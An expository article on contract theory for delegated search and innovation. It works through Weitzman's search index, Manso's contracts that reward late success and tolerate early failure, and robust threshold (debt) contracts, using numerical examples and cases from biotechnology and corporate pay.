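# Paying an Agent to Explore: Contracts That Induce Costly Search and Their Limits

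## What makes delegated exploration hard

In delegated exploration, one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to look for something better than what the principal already has. For example, a drug company might fund a laboratory's search for a new compound, or a publisher might back an author. The subject belongs to contract theory, the part of economics that studies how payments and rights can get people with different interests to work together. Paying for exploration is difficult because an honest search often finds nothing, and a principal who sees only the result cannot tell an honest failure from a search that never took place.

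Biotechnology offers a well-documented case. Lerner and Malmendier (2008), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, studied 580 agreements in which pharmaceutical companies financed research at biotechnology firms. Typically a large pharmaceutical company puts up the money and later sells the drug, while a small biotechnology firm does most of the research and collects royalties. But the firm's scientists usually have several projects going at once, including some for other partners, some that belong wholly to the firm, and some that mainly interest the scientists as academics. Executives told Lerner and Malmendier that they worried a good deal about researchers spending one partner's money on another project. In 1978 ALZA, a Californian drug delivery company, signed a research agreement with the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy. The two fell out over ALZA's work with third parties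 and its scientists' publications, and the collaboration ended in 1981. Partners can write the experiments into the contract if they can name a lead compound at the start, but often they can't because nobody has found the compound yet.

### Who knows what, who pays, and for what

Durandard, Vaidya and Xu (2025), in *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search*, model an agent who has a set of projects. Each project has a cost and an uncertain prize, which the agent learns only by paying the cost. The agent tries as many projects as seems worthwhile, then hands over one prize. The contract specifies the agent's pay for every prize the agent might present, and the pay can depend on nothing else. The principal gets the prize minus the pay, and the agent gets the pay minus the cost of every project tried, including the failures.

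The agent knows all of these projects, but in this version the principal knows only one, such as an author's pitch or an inventor's prototype. *Designing Exploration Contracts* (Hoefer, Schecker and Schewior, 2024) uses much the same contract, with one payment for each possible prize, but lets the principal calculate with the full list of projects.

In the drug case, the sponsor provides the cash, so the cost that the agent bears is best read as what the biotechnology firm gives up by doing the sponsor's work, such as the hours its scientists could have spent on a drug that the firm owns outright.

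Economists call the central difficulty hidden action, or moral hazard. The contract cannot include terms about the agent's choices, so it can tie pay only to results. Sometimes this is because the principal cannot observe those choices. *Contract Theory* (2016), from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, explains that even a principal who can observe them may be unable to describe them in advance or prove them to a court. In exploration, the hidden choices include what to try, in what order, and when to give up, as well as the textbook choice of how hard to work.

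Most of the difficulty comes from a further restriction, limited liability, which means the agent's pay can never be negative. The principal can therefore reward success but cannot fine failure. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) illustrates the resulting loss with a small example. An agent can do nothing, exert moderate effort at a cost of 1, or exert full effort at a cost of 2. Doing nothing produces nothing. Moderate effort produces a result worth either 7 or 1, with equal chance. Full effort raises the chance of the 7 to five in six.

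The best contract for the principal pays 3 when the result is worth 7 and nothing otherwise. Going from moderate to full effort costs the agent 1 more and raises the chance of being paid by 1/3, from 1/2 to 5/6, so the agent would prefer moderate effort at any payment below 3. With full effort, the agent expects to be paid 2.5 for work that costs 2. The extra 0.5 is a rent, meaning what the agent expects to earn beyond the cost of the work. Full effort creates a surplus of 4 (an expected result of 6, less the cost of 2), and the principal keeps 3.5 of it. If pay could go below zero, the principal could remove the rent by reducing every payment by 0.5, which wouldn't change the agent's incentive to work hard.

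### Selling the project to the agent

In theory, the principal can solve this problem by selling the project to the agent for a fixed price. The agent then bears every cost and keeps every gain, and so makes the choices the principal would dictate if able to observe everything, an outcome economists call the first best. In the example above, full effort is worth 4 to an owner, moderate effort 3 and idleness nothing. An owner therefore chooses full effort, and a principal who charges 4 takes the whole surplus without monitoring the agent. The same applies to exploration, since an agent who keeps all the prizes and bears all the search costs has every reason to search well.

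The sale requires an agent who does not mind risk and who has the money, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences states both conditions explicitly. An agent who pays 4 and gets a result worth 1 has lost 3, on top of the effort. Letting an agent with no money pay afterwards does not help, because an agent whose result is worth 1 would still owe the principal 3, and limited liability forbids that negative payment. Borrowing the price from a bank does not help either, because the bank is then in the principal's position, with a claim on a search that it cannot watch.

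A lack of cash constrains research firms in biotechnology. Lerner and Malmendier model a research firm that has no cash to pay its sponsor. If the firm in their model has cash, the sponsor can obtain the first-best payoff even when the contract cannot specify the research.

Setting the price is also hard, because the value of the agent's projects depends on things the agent knows and the principal may not. A principal who knows one project can safely ask for its surplus but, as Durandard and colleagues point out, will then receive exactly that sum however good the agent's other projects are.

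### Weitzman's rule

An agent who did buy the projects would face a pure search problem, which Martin Weitzman solved in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In his model, a searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes ("box" and "project" mean the same thing in this literature). Each box has its own opening cost and its own distribution of prizes, and the contents of one box carry no information about any other. Pandora opens boxes one at a time, paying for each one she opens. She may stop whenever she likes, and she keeps only the best prize found so far.

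The possible plans multiply quickly, since the best next step might depend on everything found up to then. Weitzman showed that one number per project is enough. This number is the project's index, or reservation value: the sure prize that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to open the project. Without discounting, the index r is the solution of

cost = E[max(prize − r, 0)]

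where E stands for the expected value. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize beats r. It counts a disappointing prize as zero and not as a loss, because a disappointed searcher simply keeps r.

The best plan is then to open projects in descending order of their index and stop when the best prize in hand exceeds the index of every unopened project.

Two simple projects show the rule at work.

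| Project | Cost | Prize | Expected net value alone | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 or 0, equal chance | 30 | 60 |
| B | 0 | 50 for certain | 50 | 50 |

With a sure 60 in hand, opening A gains 40 half of the time, which is 20 on average and just covers the cost. So A's index is 60. For projects that either succeed or yield nothing, Weitzman gives a shortcut: subtract from the success prize the cost divided by the chance of success, here 100 − 20/0.5. B's index is simply its prize. (Strictly, any r from 50 upwards solves the equation when the cost is zero, and Durandard and colleagues take the smallest.)

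Anyone who had to pick one project would pick B, since its 50 is more than A's 30. A searcher can do better by opening A first, which yields 100 half of the time, and falling back on B's 50 otherwise. After the cost of 20, this is worth 55 on average. The extra 5 over the sure 50 is the option value of search, which comes from being able to try A and still have B if A fails. Because B is free, the searcher can also collect it first without losing anything, as long as they then open A.

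Order starts to matter when both projects cost something, and Weitzman gives an example in which the best order is not obvious. A research department is considering two technologies for the same product. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal chance. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the best plan starts with omega and is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha, even though alpha is cheaper, faster, less variable and worth more on its own (55.5 against 19.7).

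The margin is small, but the reason for it is general. It is easier to see without discounting, as in the version of the example in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023), where alpha's index is 70 and omega's is 140. A searcher who starts with alpha always pays for both, because even a saving of 100 is below omega's index. A searcher who starts with omega has a one-in-five chance of finding the 240 and stopping without paying alpha's 15. Avoiding that cost one time in five is worth 3 on average, which is the whole difference between the 78 expected from starting with omega and the 75 expected from starting with alpha.

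A project's index depends on its chance of a very good outcome, not on how bad its bad outcomes are. Weitzman observed that rearranging the prizes below the index doesn't change it, while spreading out the prizes at the top raises it. Risky projects tend to go first because they offer a chance to end the search early.

Beyhaghi and Cai describe a later proof, by Kleinberg and colleagues, that helps explain why a separate number for each project is enough. Suppose every project is free to open but its prize is capped at its index. The expected value of the best capped prize is then an upper limit on what any search plan can earn in the original problem, and Weitzman's rule reaches that limit. By the definition of the index, the cost of opening a project equals, on average, the part of its prize that lies above the index, so the two cancel. A plan loses value if it opens a project, finds a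 prize above the index and then takes a different prize, which Weitzman's rule never does. For A and B, the capped prizes are 60 or 0 and a sure 50. The better of the two is 60 half the time and 50 otherwise, which averages 55, as before.

Weitzman acknowledged that this simple result depends heavily on his assumptions. He assumed that the searcher cannot work on projects in parallel or abandon one halfway, does not mind risk, and learns nothing about one project from another. Limiting the number of attempts is enough to make the rule fail. For example, if the department could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha.

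### When someone else does the searching

When an agent searches in Pandora's place, the principal wants it to try A and fall back on B. But a proper search ends with B's 50 half of the time, so a principal who receives 50 cannot tell whether the agent tried A or went straight to B. Reimbursing the 20 spent on A doesn't help, because the agent could collect the 20 without trying A and hand over B.

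The principal can still pay for results, but the agent will then rank projects by what they pay the agent rather than by their prizes. Suppose the agent gets half of any prize. B brings the agent 25 at no cost. Opening A first brings the agent 50 or 25 with equal chance, minus the full cost of 20, for an expected 17.5. The agent therefore takes B without opening A, and the option value of 5 is lost. Sharing the prize halves the agent's gain from a success but leaves the agent bearing the whole cost of trying.

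Selling both projects to the agent for 55 would restore the right search, but the agent would lose 25 half of the time, so an agent without money cannot accept. The remaining option is to change how the agent's pay depends on the prize, for instance with a debt contract, under which the principal keeps the prize up to a threshold and the agent keeps the rest. How well any such contract works depends on what the principal knows about the projects and what the agent can do after a failure.

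### Different projects, repeated draws, or one uncertain project

In Weitzman's problem, the agent tries each project at most once and moves on to a different one if it disappoints. Hoefer et al. and Durandard et al. both study contracts for this setting. The principal has to care about what the agent searches for as well as how long it searches, because a safe project that pays a little can crowd out a risky one that might pay a lot.

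In other models the agent draws repeatedly from the same source, as in drilling exploratory wells in one oil field or testing a series of molecules with similar structures. All the boxes are now alike, so their order no longer matters and the agent only has to decide when to stop. As Weitzman noted, the index is also the value of the whole search when the supply of identical boxes is unlimited. If the agent could repeat Project A at will, it would need two tries on average to get the 100, at a total cost of 40, leaving 60.

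Delegating such a search can go wrong even though the only choice is when to stop. Ulbricht (2016), in *Optimal delegated search with adverse selection and moral hazard*, considered a principal who can neither watch the search nor tell how good the source is. The search almost always stops too early in this case, but delegation is efficient if the principal can do either one.

The remaining setting has a single project that may be impossible. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) analyse a long-term contract for such a project in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*. They assume that in each period the agent secretly works, at a cost, or shirks, that success requires both work and a good project, and that neither side knows at the start whether the project is good. Failure is therefore informative, as it is in simpler two-period models where the agent chooses between a known method and a new one.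 Suppose the project has a one-half chance of being good, and work on a good project succeeds half of the time in each period. The chance that the project is good drops to a third after one failed attempt and to a fifth after two. An agent who secretly shirked in the first period has learned nothing and still puts the chance at one half, while a principal who believes the agent worked puts it at a third.

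## Paying for late success and tolerating early failure

A bonus for success gives the agent a reason to avoid anything that will probably fail. If the agent already has a method that usually works, a bigger bonus may only make the agent more likely to stick with it. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) showed that the cheapest contract that gets the agent to try something new pays nothing for early success and sometimes pays for early failure.

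### Two periods and three hidden choices

In Manso's model, an agent works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the agent secretly chooses to shirk, which takes no effort, to use a known method whose chance of success is also known, or to try a new method whose chance of success is unknown. The principal sees only the successes and failures, so the contract can set a payment for each first-period outcome and for each of the four possible two-period records. No payment can be negative, and both sides are risk-neutral.

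Exploitation here means using the known method twice. Exploration means trying the new method first, staying with it after a success, and going back to the known method after a failure. Unlike Weitzman's searcher, this agent can repeat whatever worked.

Let k be the known method's chance of success, n the new method's chance on the first try, and m the new method's chance once it has succeeded. Manso assumes that n < k < m, so the new method starts out looking worse than the known one and looks better after one success. Exploitation yields 2k successes on average. Exploration yields n in the first period and then either m or k, which adds up to n + nm + (1 − n)k. Exploration therefore yields more when

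n > k / (1 + m − k)

Suppose the known method succeeds half of the time, and the new one succeeds 45 per cent of the time at first and 70 per cent after a success. The right-hand side is then about 0.417, so exploring yields 1.04 successes on average, compared with 1 for the known method. Trying the new method loses an average of 0.05 successes in the first period. It gains 0.2 in the second if the first try worked, which happens 45 per cent of the time, so the average gain is 0.09. Exploring has this option value because the agent can return to the known method after a failure.

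A longer horizon would justify a larger initial sacrifice for exploration, because the agent could use a good method for more periods. Working in a team would too, because one member's discovery helps everyone.

### A bonus for every success

In the same example, suppose shirking succeeds a quarter of the time, and each use of the known method costs the agent 1 while each use of the new method costs 2. To get the agent to use the known method twice, the principal pays 4 for every success, early or late. Working instead of shirking raises the chance of success by 0.25 and costs the agent 1, so 4 is just enough to make working worthwhile. Over the two uses, the principal pays 4 on average for work that costs the agent 2.

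Sometimes the agent would rather experiment than do routine work, perhaps because routine work is dull. A principal who wants exploitation must then add a premium for a first-period success, which the known method is more likely to produce. In this example, the premium is needed only if the new method costs the agent less than about 1.11.

The bonus of 4 per success does not get the agent to explore. An agent who explores would earn 4.16 on average, but exploring would cost an average of 3.45 (2 in the first period, then 2 after a success or 1 after a failure). The agent would keep 0.71, compared with 2 from using the known method twice. A large enough bonus would work, but exploration adds only 0.04 successes on average and costs the agent an extra 1.45, so the bonus would have to reach 36.25 per success. The principal would then pay 37.7 on average.

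### Paying for the record instead

A contract that bases pay on the order of successes and failures can achieve the same thing for 7.6. The table shows how likely each record is under exploration and exploitation, and what the cheapest contract pays for it.

| Record | Chance if exploring | Chance with known method twice | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 0.315 | 0.25 | 20.8 |
| Success, failure | 0.135 | 0.25 | 0 |
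| Failure, success | 0.275 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Failure, failure | 0.275 | 0.25 | 0 |

The principal pays nothing for a first-period success alone. The known method is more likely to produce one, so rewarding it would encourage the agent to use that method instead of exploring. A second success is better evidence than the first that the agent explored, because after one success the new method has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding again, while the known method still has only 50 per cent.

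After a failure, the principal wants the agent to return to the known method and only has to prevent shirking. The ordinary bonus of 4 is enough for that. It also leaves an agent who has failed once with an expected gain of 1 in the second period, since expected pay is 2 and the work costs 1.

Exploring costs the agent 1.45 more than using the known method. The bonus of 4 after a failure offsets 0.1 of this, because explorers collect it slightly more often, and the payment for two successes has to offset the remaining 1.35. Each unit of that payment offsets 0.065, because exploring raises the probability of two successes from 0.25 to 0.315. So the payment must be 1.35/0.065, or about 20.8. Manso's general formula gives the same figure in two parts: 15 to stop the agent from shirking, and 5.8 more to stop the agent from using the known method. If the new method cost less than about 1.6 times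 as much as the known one, the second part would be zero.

Two agents with one success each can therefore earn different amounts. An agent who fails and then succeeds gets 4, while one who succeeds and then fails gets nothing. The agent still prefers to succeed early, because it can expect to net about 12.5 in the second period after a success with the new method and only 1 after a failure. The contract tolerates failure in the sense that an agent who fails early does no worse than one who played safe and had a short-lived success.

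### When a failure earns money

Two successes are a useful sign of exploration in this example because explorers achieve them 1.26 times as often as agents who use the known method. A first failure is a weaker sign. Explorers fail first 55 per cent of the time and users of the known method 50 per cent, a ratio of 1.1. These are likelihood ratios, and they determine what the principal should pay for. Manso calls exploration radical if a first failure is at least as strong a sign as two successes, that is, if

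(1 − n) / (1 − k) ≥ nm / k²

and moderate otherwise. Only radical exploration can justify paying for failure itself.

In the moderate example, the principal can encourage exploration more cheaply by paying for two successes than by paying for failure. Making exploration 1 unit more attractive relative to exploitation costs about 4.8 on average through the payment for two successes, and 11 through a payment for failure.

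Suppose instead that the known method is already very good. Shirking succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the known method 80 per cent, and the new method 70 per cent at first and 95 per cent after a success. The known method costs the agent 1 and the new one 1.5. Exploration yields 1.605 successes on average, barely more than the 1.6 from exploitation. Explorers are only 1.04 times as likely as exploiters to succeed twice, but 1.5 times as likely to fail at first. Making exploration 1 unit more attractive therefore costs 26.6 through the payment for two successes, but only 3 through a payment for early failure.

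The best contract pays about 3.9 for a first failure, 2.5 more if a success follows, and 10.5 for two successes.

| Record | Chance if exploring | Chance with known method twice | Chance if shirking first, then known method | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 0.665 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 10.5 |
| Success, failure | 0.035 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 6.4 |
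| Failure, failure | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 3.9 |

An agent who fails twice earns 3.9, while one who succeeds and then fails earns nothing, because a success followed by a failure is the strongest sign that the agent played safe. It happens to 3.5 per cent of explorers and to 16 per cent of agents who use the known method twice.

The contract costs the principal 8.7 on average. Without a payment for failure, the principal would have to offer 26 for two successes and would pay 17.9 on average. Paying for failure therefore roughly halves the expected payment, even though the agent doesn't mind risk and needs no insurance. Whether to pay for failure depends on costs as well as likelihood ratios. If the new method cost less than about 1.2 times as much as the known one, the agent would not be tempted by the known method, and the best contract would pay nothing for a first failure.

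In *Incentives for Innovation*, a survey of this research, Ederer and Manso compare the argument with an older one by the economist Bengt Holmström. Holmström reasoned that pay should depend less on results because they are a noisy measure of innovative work. In Manso's model, pay depends heavily on results, but on their order as well as their number. Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov (2026), in *Rewarding success and failure*, study how such payments can instead be used to sort agents by how optimistic they are about a project.

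### What exploration costs the principal

Even these contracts, the cheapest that induce exploration, may cost the principal more than exploration is worth. In the moderate example, exploration costs the principal 7.6 instead of 4 and brings 0.04 more successes, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth more than about 91 to the principal. Someone who did the work personally would bear 1.45 in extra costs for the same gain, and would explore once a success was worth more than about 36. If a success is worth between 36 and 91, exploration is worth doing personally but too expensive to delegate. In the radical example, exploration adds so little that the principal needs a success to be worth more than 900.

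Manso's own charts show the same separation. They assume that the new method succeeds 30 per cent of the time at first and 70 per cent after a success, while the known method succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Exploration then yields 0.86 successes on average over the two periods, and exploitation yields 1. The charts show what it would cost to induce exploration, but not that a principal who cares only about these two periods should do so.

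### Does paying for failure invite shirking?

One objection to rewarding failure is that an agent can fail by shirking. In the radical example, an agent who shirks fails 60 per cent of the time and collects the 3.9 twice as often as an honest explorer. In a single period this objection would be decisive, since a reward for failure makes shirking more attractive than either method.

In Manso's solution, the payment for failure must be paired with a larger payment for two successes. Of the 10.5 in the example, 7.1 would be enough to prevent shirking if failure paid nothing, and the other 3.4 offsets the temptation to shirk that the failure payment creates. A shirker is more likely to collect the failure payment but has less than half an explorer's chance of earning the 10.5. After costs, the agent expects about 5.9 from exploring, from using the known method twice, or from shirking first and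 then using the known method, so the contract makes exploring just good enough to choose.

An agent who succeeds might also hide or destroy the result to collect the payment for failure. Manso replies that the agent would then lose the chance of the payment for two successes. In the example, an agent who has just succeeded with the new method expects to net about 8.5 by continuing. Destroying the result would bring 3.9 immediately and 1 from the second period, or 4.9 in total. Shirking and ensuring failure is also worth 4.9, less than the 5.9 from exploring.

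The answer holds within the model, but only if the second period is worth staying for. An agent who plans to leave, or who doubts that the principal will pay the 10.5, has an incentive to put in little effort, fail, and take the 3.9.

### Why short-term contracts fail

The second doubt is reasonable. After a first success in the moderate example, the principal could get the agent to use the new method again for a bonus of only 5, because the new method now raises the chance of success by 0.2 over the known one and costs 1 more. A principal who could set new terms each period would offer 5 instead of the 20.8 in the original contract, and an agent who foresaw this would not explore.

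Raising first-period pay can't solve the problem. An agent who uses the known method with probability 0.8 and shirks with probability 0.2 succeeds 45 per cent of the time, as often as one who tries the new method, but at an average cost of 0.8 instead of 2. Any payment that depends only on the first-period result is so worth the same to both. The second period does not help either, because a principal who then pays only what is needed leaves a successful explorer no better off than an agent who reached the same result another way. No sequence of short-term contracts can induce exploration here or in the radical example.

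Manso finds that short-term contracts can work if the agent's cost of using the new method is low enough, but that they cost the principal more than a long-term contract because the principal has to pay before the second-period evidence is in. Exploitation doesn't require a long-term contract, because the bonus of 4 per success is the same in each period and the principal can offer it one period at a time.

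Ide (2024), in *Dual Moral Hazard and the Tyranny of Success*, studies a different failure of commitment. In the model, the principal divides resources between a safe option and a risky one that the agent must work to set up. The agent will do this work only if pay depends on the risky option's success. A principal who has not committed to a plan then stops experimenting too early, and the problem gets worse as the safe option becomes more profitable.

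### Firing after a failure

The threat of dismissal after a failure has two opposite effects on exploration. It discourages shirking, because shirkers fail most often, but it also encourages the agent to use the known method, which is the surest way to keep the job.

The radical example shows how the second effect limits what the principal can save. An agent who has failed once expects 2 in second-period wages for work that costs 1. If the principal fires the agent, the agent loses that gain of 1 and is less willing to risk failure. To keep the agent willing to explore, the principal must raise the payment for failure from 3.9 to 4.9. Firing therefore saves 2 in wages but adds 1 in severance pay.

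A principal who waits until after the failure to decide whether to keep the agent ignores the effect on the first period, and would fire the agent whenever the second-period work was worth less than 2. The same principal does better by promising at the outset to keep the agent as long as that work is worth more than 1. Under this promise, which Manso calls excessive continuation, the principal keeps the agent in some cases where firing would look better at the time. Excessive continuation can also be optimal in moderate exploration, where the contract pays nothing directly for failure, because the agent still has the job after failing.

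The result reverses if shirking is the only temptation. The threat of dismissal then lets the principal pay less, and the best contract fires the agent more readily than the second-period calculation alone would justify. When the principal wants exploitation, the threat always helps the principal because it deters both shirking and unwanted experiments.

Tolerating early failure may also affect which projects get started. In *Innovation Policies*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors require a larger share of the company in return for tolerance, and that the extra share grows with how radical the innovation is. Investors who commit to tolerating early failure therefore choose less radical projects, and the most radical ones can start only with investors who make no such commitment. Manso's result that tolerance encourages exploration does not contradict theirs, because he takes the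 project as given.

### Telling the agent how things are going

So far the agent has known whether the first period was a success. But the principal often knows better, for example when a company can judge the market for a product its researchers are still developing. Manso asks whether the principal should share such information before the second period.

A principal who wants exploitation should not tell the agent the first result. The agent is supposed to do the same thing in both periods regardless of that result, so knowing it can only give the agent more ways to adjust effort to the principal's disadvantage. A principal who wants exploration has to share the result, because the agent must know whether to stay with the new method or go back to the known one. In the moderate example, an agent who tried the new method twice without hearing the first result would average 0.9 successes,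 fewer than with the known method, because the gain from exploring comes entirely from changing course after a failure.

In *Motivating Innovation with Misspecified Contracts*, Mudekereza (2026) shows that precise feedback can backfire if the agent doubts the principal's understanding of the project. In Manso's model, an early success makes further work on the new method easier to motivate because it makes the method look better. Mudekereza's agent also considers whether the principal's models would have predicted the success. If the success was very unlikely under those models, the agent trusts them less. A distrustful agent gives extra weight to the possibility that a promised bonus will never arrive, so beyond some point a larger bonus adds almost no motivation. Mudekereza proves that an early success can make the agent so distrustful that no contract will get the agent to continue, and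 calls this a breakthrough trap.

Mudekereza illustrates the problem with LK-99, a material that some researchers announced in 2023 as a room-temperature superconductor. A scientist who gets a promising result and then traces it to an impurity has a success on record but less reason to believe in the project. One remedy is for the principal to give deliberately vague feedback, reporting some early failures as favourable, so that a favourable report is less surprising and does less damage to the agent's trust. Another is to hand the project to a new agent after the success, although the usual practice is to replace people who fail.

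### Stock options, severance pay and tenure

Manso translates the contract into familiar parts of executive pay. The manager receives a stock option that can be exercised only at the end of the second period, at a price equal to the value of one success. The option therefore pays out only after two successes. If the first period fails, the option becomes nearly worthless and the manager has no reason to work. The company can then lower the exercise price (called repricing), so that a later success pays again and the manager keeps some reward despite the failure. If the company dismisses the manager instead, a golden parachute (severance pay agreed in advance) provides the payment for failure.

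The promise not to dismiss someone too quickly can take several forms. Managers are hard to remove when the board is friendly or ownership is spread across many shareholders. Universities grant tenure, which lets researchers take up questions that may lead nowhere. In venture capital, the fund's managing partner often decides when to stop a project and shares in the profits but not the losses, which gives the partner a reason to keep projects going longer than would otherwise be efficient. Founders usually earn little from early successes and make most of their money when the company goes public or is sold.

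Ordinary employees rarely have such contracts, partly because nobody can verify one employee's long-term contribution. Companies rely on reputation instead. Manso describes how Bank of America set aside 25 branches to test new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30 per cent. In its first year the team failed only 10 per cent of the time. Its leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." Executives considered raising the target to 40 per cent. The team evidently did not believe that failure was safe, despite the target. Large rewards for late success are easier to make credible. Ederer and Manso mention a physicist at Applied Materials, a maker of chip-making equipment, who led the development of a very successful product. The physicist earned more than 800,000 dollars from it in 1989, which was more than the chief executive earned.

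Bankruptcy law can play a similar role for entrepreneurs. A law that cancels a failed founder's debts and lets the founder keep some property works like a payment for failure, while a law that puts creditors first resembles the contract for exploitation. Manso suggests that governments may have reason to impose the lenient version on everyone, because explorers produce knowledge that others can use for free and so tend to explore too little.

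Critics regard golden parachutes, option repricing and managerial entrenchment as rewards for poor performance. Manso argues that they may form part of the best contract for exploration, so restricting them could reduce innovation. In his model, however, paying for failure is justified only when exploration is radical and the agent is strongly tempted to use the known method, and only in a contract that pays nothing for early success. A manager who runs an established business in the usual way should get no such payment. Manso leaves the question of whether these practices actually increase innovation to empirical work. In a laboratory experiment, he and Ederer found that subjects explored more under pay that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success.

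### What the principal can see and needs to know

These results all depend on the agent's choice of method being hidden. Sometimes it is visible, as when a company launches a new product or enters a new country. Celentani, Loveira and Ruiz-Verdú (2023), in *Optimal Incentives for Corporate Innovation*, analyse a manager who first does costly research that nobody else can observe, then makes an observable choice between innovating and carrying on as before. The owners want the manager to do the research and act on it.

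Suppose the established business succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the innovation's success rate is equally likely to be 80 or 20 per cent. Research costs the manager 1 and correctly identifies the innovation's success rate nine times out of ten. The formula of Celentani and colleagues then gives a payment of about 8.3 for a successful innovation, nothing for a failed one, and a flat 4.2 for continuing the established business, whatever the result. The flat payment keeps the manager from innovating when the research is discouraging, and the large bonus makes the research worthwhile. A manager who innovates and fails earns less than one who never innovates. The principal does not need to treat failure as evidence of exploration, because the exploration is visible.

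Many cases lie between the two. Manso notes that if the principal has imperfect evidence of what the agent did, the best contract uses both that evidence and the results, and relies more on the evidence as it becomes more precise. If the new method sometimes produces a spectacular first-period success that the known method cannot, the principal may also do well to reward that success at once. Manso expects payments for failure to be more common in practice, on the grounds that spectacular early successes are rare and that innovative projects differ from others mainly in their high failure rate.

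The principal also has to know the chances of success and the costs quite precisely. The cheapest contract leaves the agent indifferent between exploring and at least one alternative, so a small error in these figures can mean the agent doesn't explore. If the new method in the moderate example succeeds 44 per cent of the time at first instead of 45, exploration still yields more successes than exploitation. But the agent now expects to earn 4.08 after costs by exploring and 4.19 by using the known method, and so doesn't explore. The payment for two successes would have to rise from 20.8 to 22.8. A principal who is unsure of the figures has to pay more to be safe, and one who doesn't know what methods the agent has cannot calculate this contract.

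## Paying only above a threshold when most projects are unknown

A principal who does not know which projects an agent could try can still choose a contract that does reasonably well whatever they are. In the model of Durandard and colleagues, the principal knows only one of the agent's projects and cannot assign probabilities to what else the agent might have, so there is no expected profit to maximise. The principal instead compares contracts by their payoff guarantee, the lowest expected payoff a contract can earn across all sets of projects that include the known one.

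Suppose the known project is Project A from the first section, which costs the agent 20 and yields 100 or 0 with equal chance. The agent might have only this project, or might also have the free 50 of Project B or a hundred projects unknown to the principal. No contract can guarantee the principal more than 30, because the agent may have only A, which is worth 30 after its cost, and an agent who expects to lose by searching will stay idle. The principal can guarantee 30 by keeping the first 60 of any prize and leaving the rest to the agent. The best contract that gives the agent a fixed share of every prize guarantees only about 13.5.

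### How pay changes the search

The agent follows Weitzman's rule, but applies it to its own pay. If w(prize) is what the contract pays for a prize, the project's induced index is the number r that solves

cost = E[max(w(prize) − r, 0)]

The induced index takes the place of the true index in deciding both what the agent opens next and when it stops.

The contract in the first section pays the agent half of any prize, so a success with A pays the agent 50. If the agent already has a sure 10, opening A gains 40 half of the time, which just covers the cost of 20. A's induced index is therefore 10, while B's is 25. Their true indices are 60 and 50, so the contract reverses the order of the two projects, which is why the agent in the first section stopped at B.

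B's index only halved, while A's fell by five-sixths. An agent who gets half of the prize but bears the full cost of 20 behaves like an owner facing a cost of 40. A fixed share therefore makes costly projects look worse relative to cheap ones.

Under a debt contract with a threshold of 40, by contrast, the agent gets 60 for a prize of 100 and 10 for a prize of 50, and the induced indices are 20 for A and 10 for B. Both have fallen by 40. In general, a threshold lowers every index that starts above it by the amount of the threshold. The order therefore stays the same, and the agent stops where an owner would, at least while projects with an index above the threshold remain.

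Durandard, Vaidya and Xu prove in *Robust Contracting for Search* (2023) that debt contracts are the only ones that never reverse the order of two projects the agent still finds profitable, and the only ones under which an extra project can never hurt the principal. If pay rises more slowly than the prize over some range, a safe project can displace a better but costlier one, as B displaced A. If pay rises faster than the prize, the agent may spend more on reaching a slightly larger prize than the improvement is worth.

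Their slides illustrate the idea with two distilleries. Buffalo Trace, the larger one, offers to pay Mystic for a call option, which would give Buffalo Trace everything above a set price. Mystic refuses: "Why try new things if there's no upside?" A debt contract gives the agent the call option instead.

### What a fixed share can guarantee

A 40 per cent share is the smallest that makes the agent willing to open A, because it pays the agent 40 half of the time and opening A costs 20. If A is the agent's only project, the principal collects the full surplus of 30. But the agent has no net gain from A, so A's induced index is zero. Suppose the agent also has a free project that yields 1, which would pay it 0.4. A success with A would then add only 39.6 half of the time, which is worth less than the cost of 20, so the agent hands over the free project without opening A and the principal receives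 0.6. A free project worth even less would also end the search, so the 40 per cent share guarantees the principal nothing.

A larger share makes A more attractive and harder to displace, but leaves the principal less of whatever the agent finds. If the agent's share is s, A's induced index is 100s − 40. A free project with a sure prize x displaces A if sx is larger than that, or in terms of the prize, if

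x > 100 − 40/s

The principal keeps a fraction 1 − s of that prize. The worst case is a free prize just large enough to end the search, which leaves the principal with (1 − s)(100 − 40/s). A risky extra project hurts the principal less, because the agent goes on to A if the extra project fails.

| Agent's share | Smallest free prize that ends the search | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | just above 0 | 0 |
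| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 63.2% | 36.8 | 13.5 |
| 80% | 50 | 10 |

The guarantee is highest when s is the square root of 0.4, or about 63 per cent. The principal then keeps about 37 per cent of a prize of about 37, which is 13.5. This is less than half of what A is worth. The agent would also end the search with a prize that an owner of both projects would use only as a fallback.

Ruling out free projects closes only a small part of the gap. If the principal knows that every other project costs the agent at least 5, the same calculation gives a best share of about 59 per cent and a guarantee of about 16.7. The case against the 40 per cent share is also plausible, since an author with an ambitious pitch may well have an old manuscript in a drawer.

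### Keeping the first 60

Now suppose the principal keeps the first 60 of any prize, where 60 is A's index, and the agent keeps the rest. A succeeds half of the time and then pays the agent 40, so the agent gets 20 on average, which again just covers the cost. If the agent has only A, the principal gets 60 half of the time, or 30 on average.

Suppose the agent has other projects besides A. If it stops without opening A, it must already hold a prize that earns it a payment, because otherwise it would lose nothing on average by opening A. Only prizes above 60 earn the agent a payment, so the principal gets 60. If the agent does open A, it eventually hands over a prize at least as good as A's. The amount the principal keeps never falls as the prize grows, so the principal gets on average at least the 30 that A alone would have brought.

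Under this contract, the free project that made the 40 per cent share fail pays the agent nothing, so the agent has no reason to stop searching and choose it.

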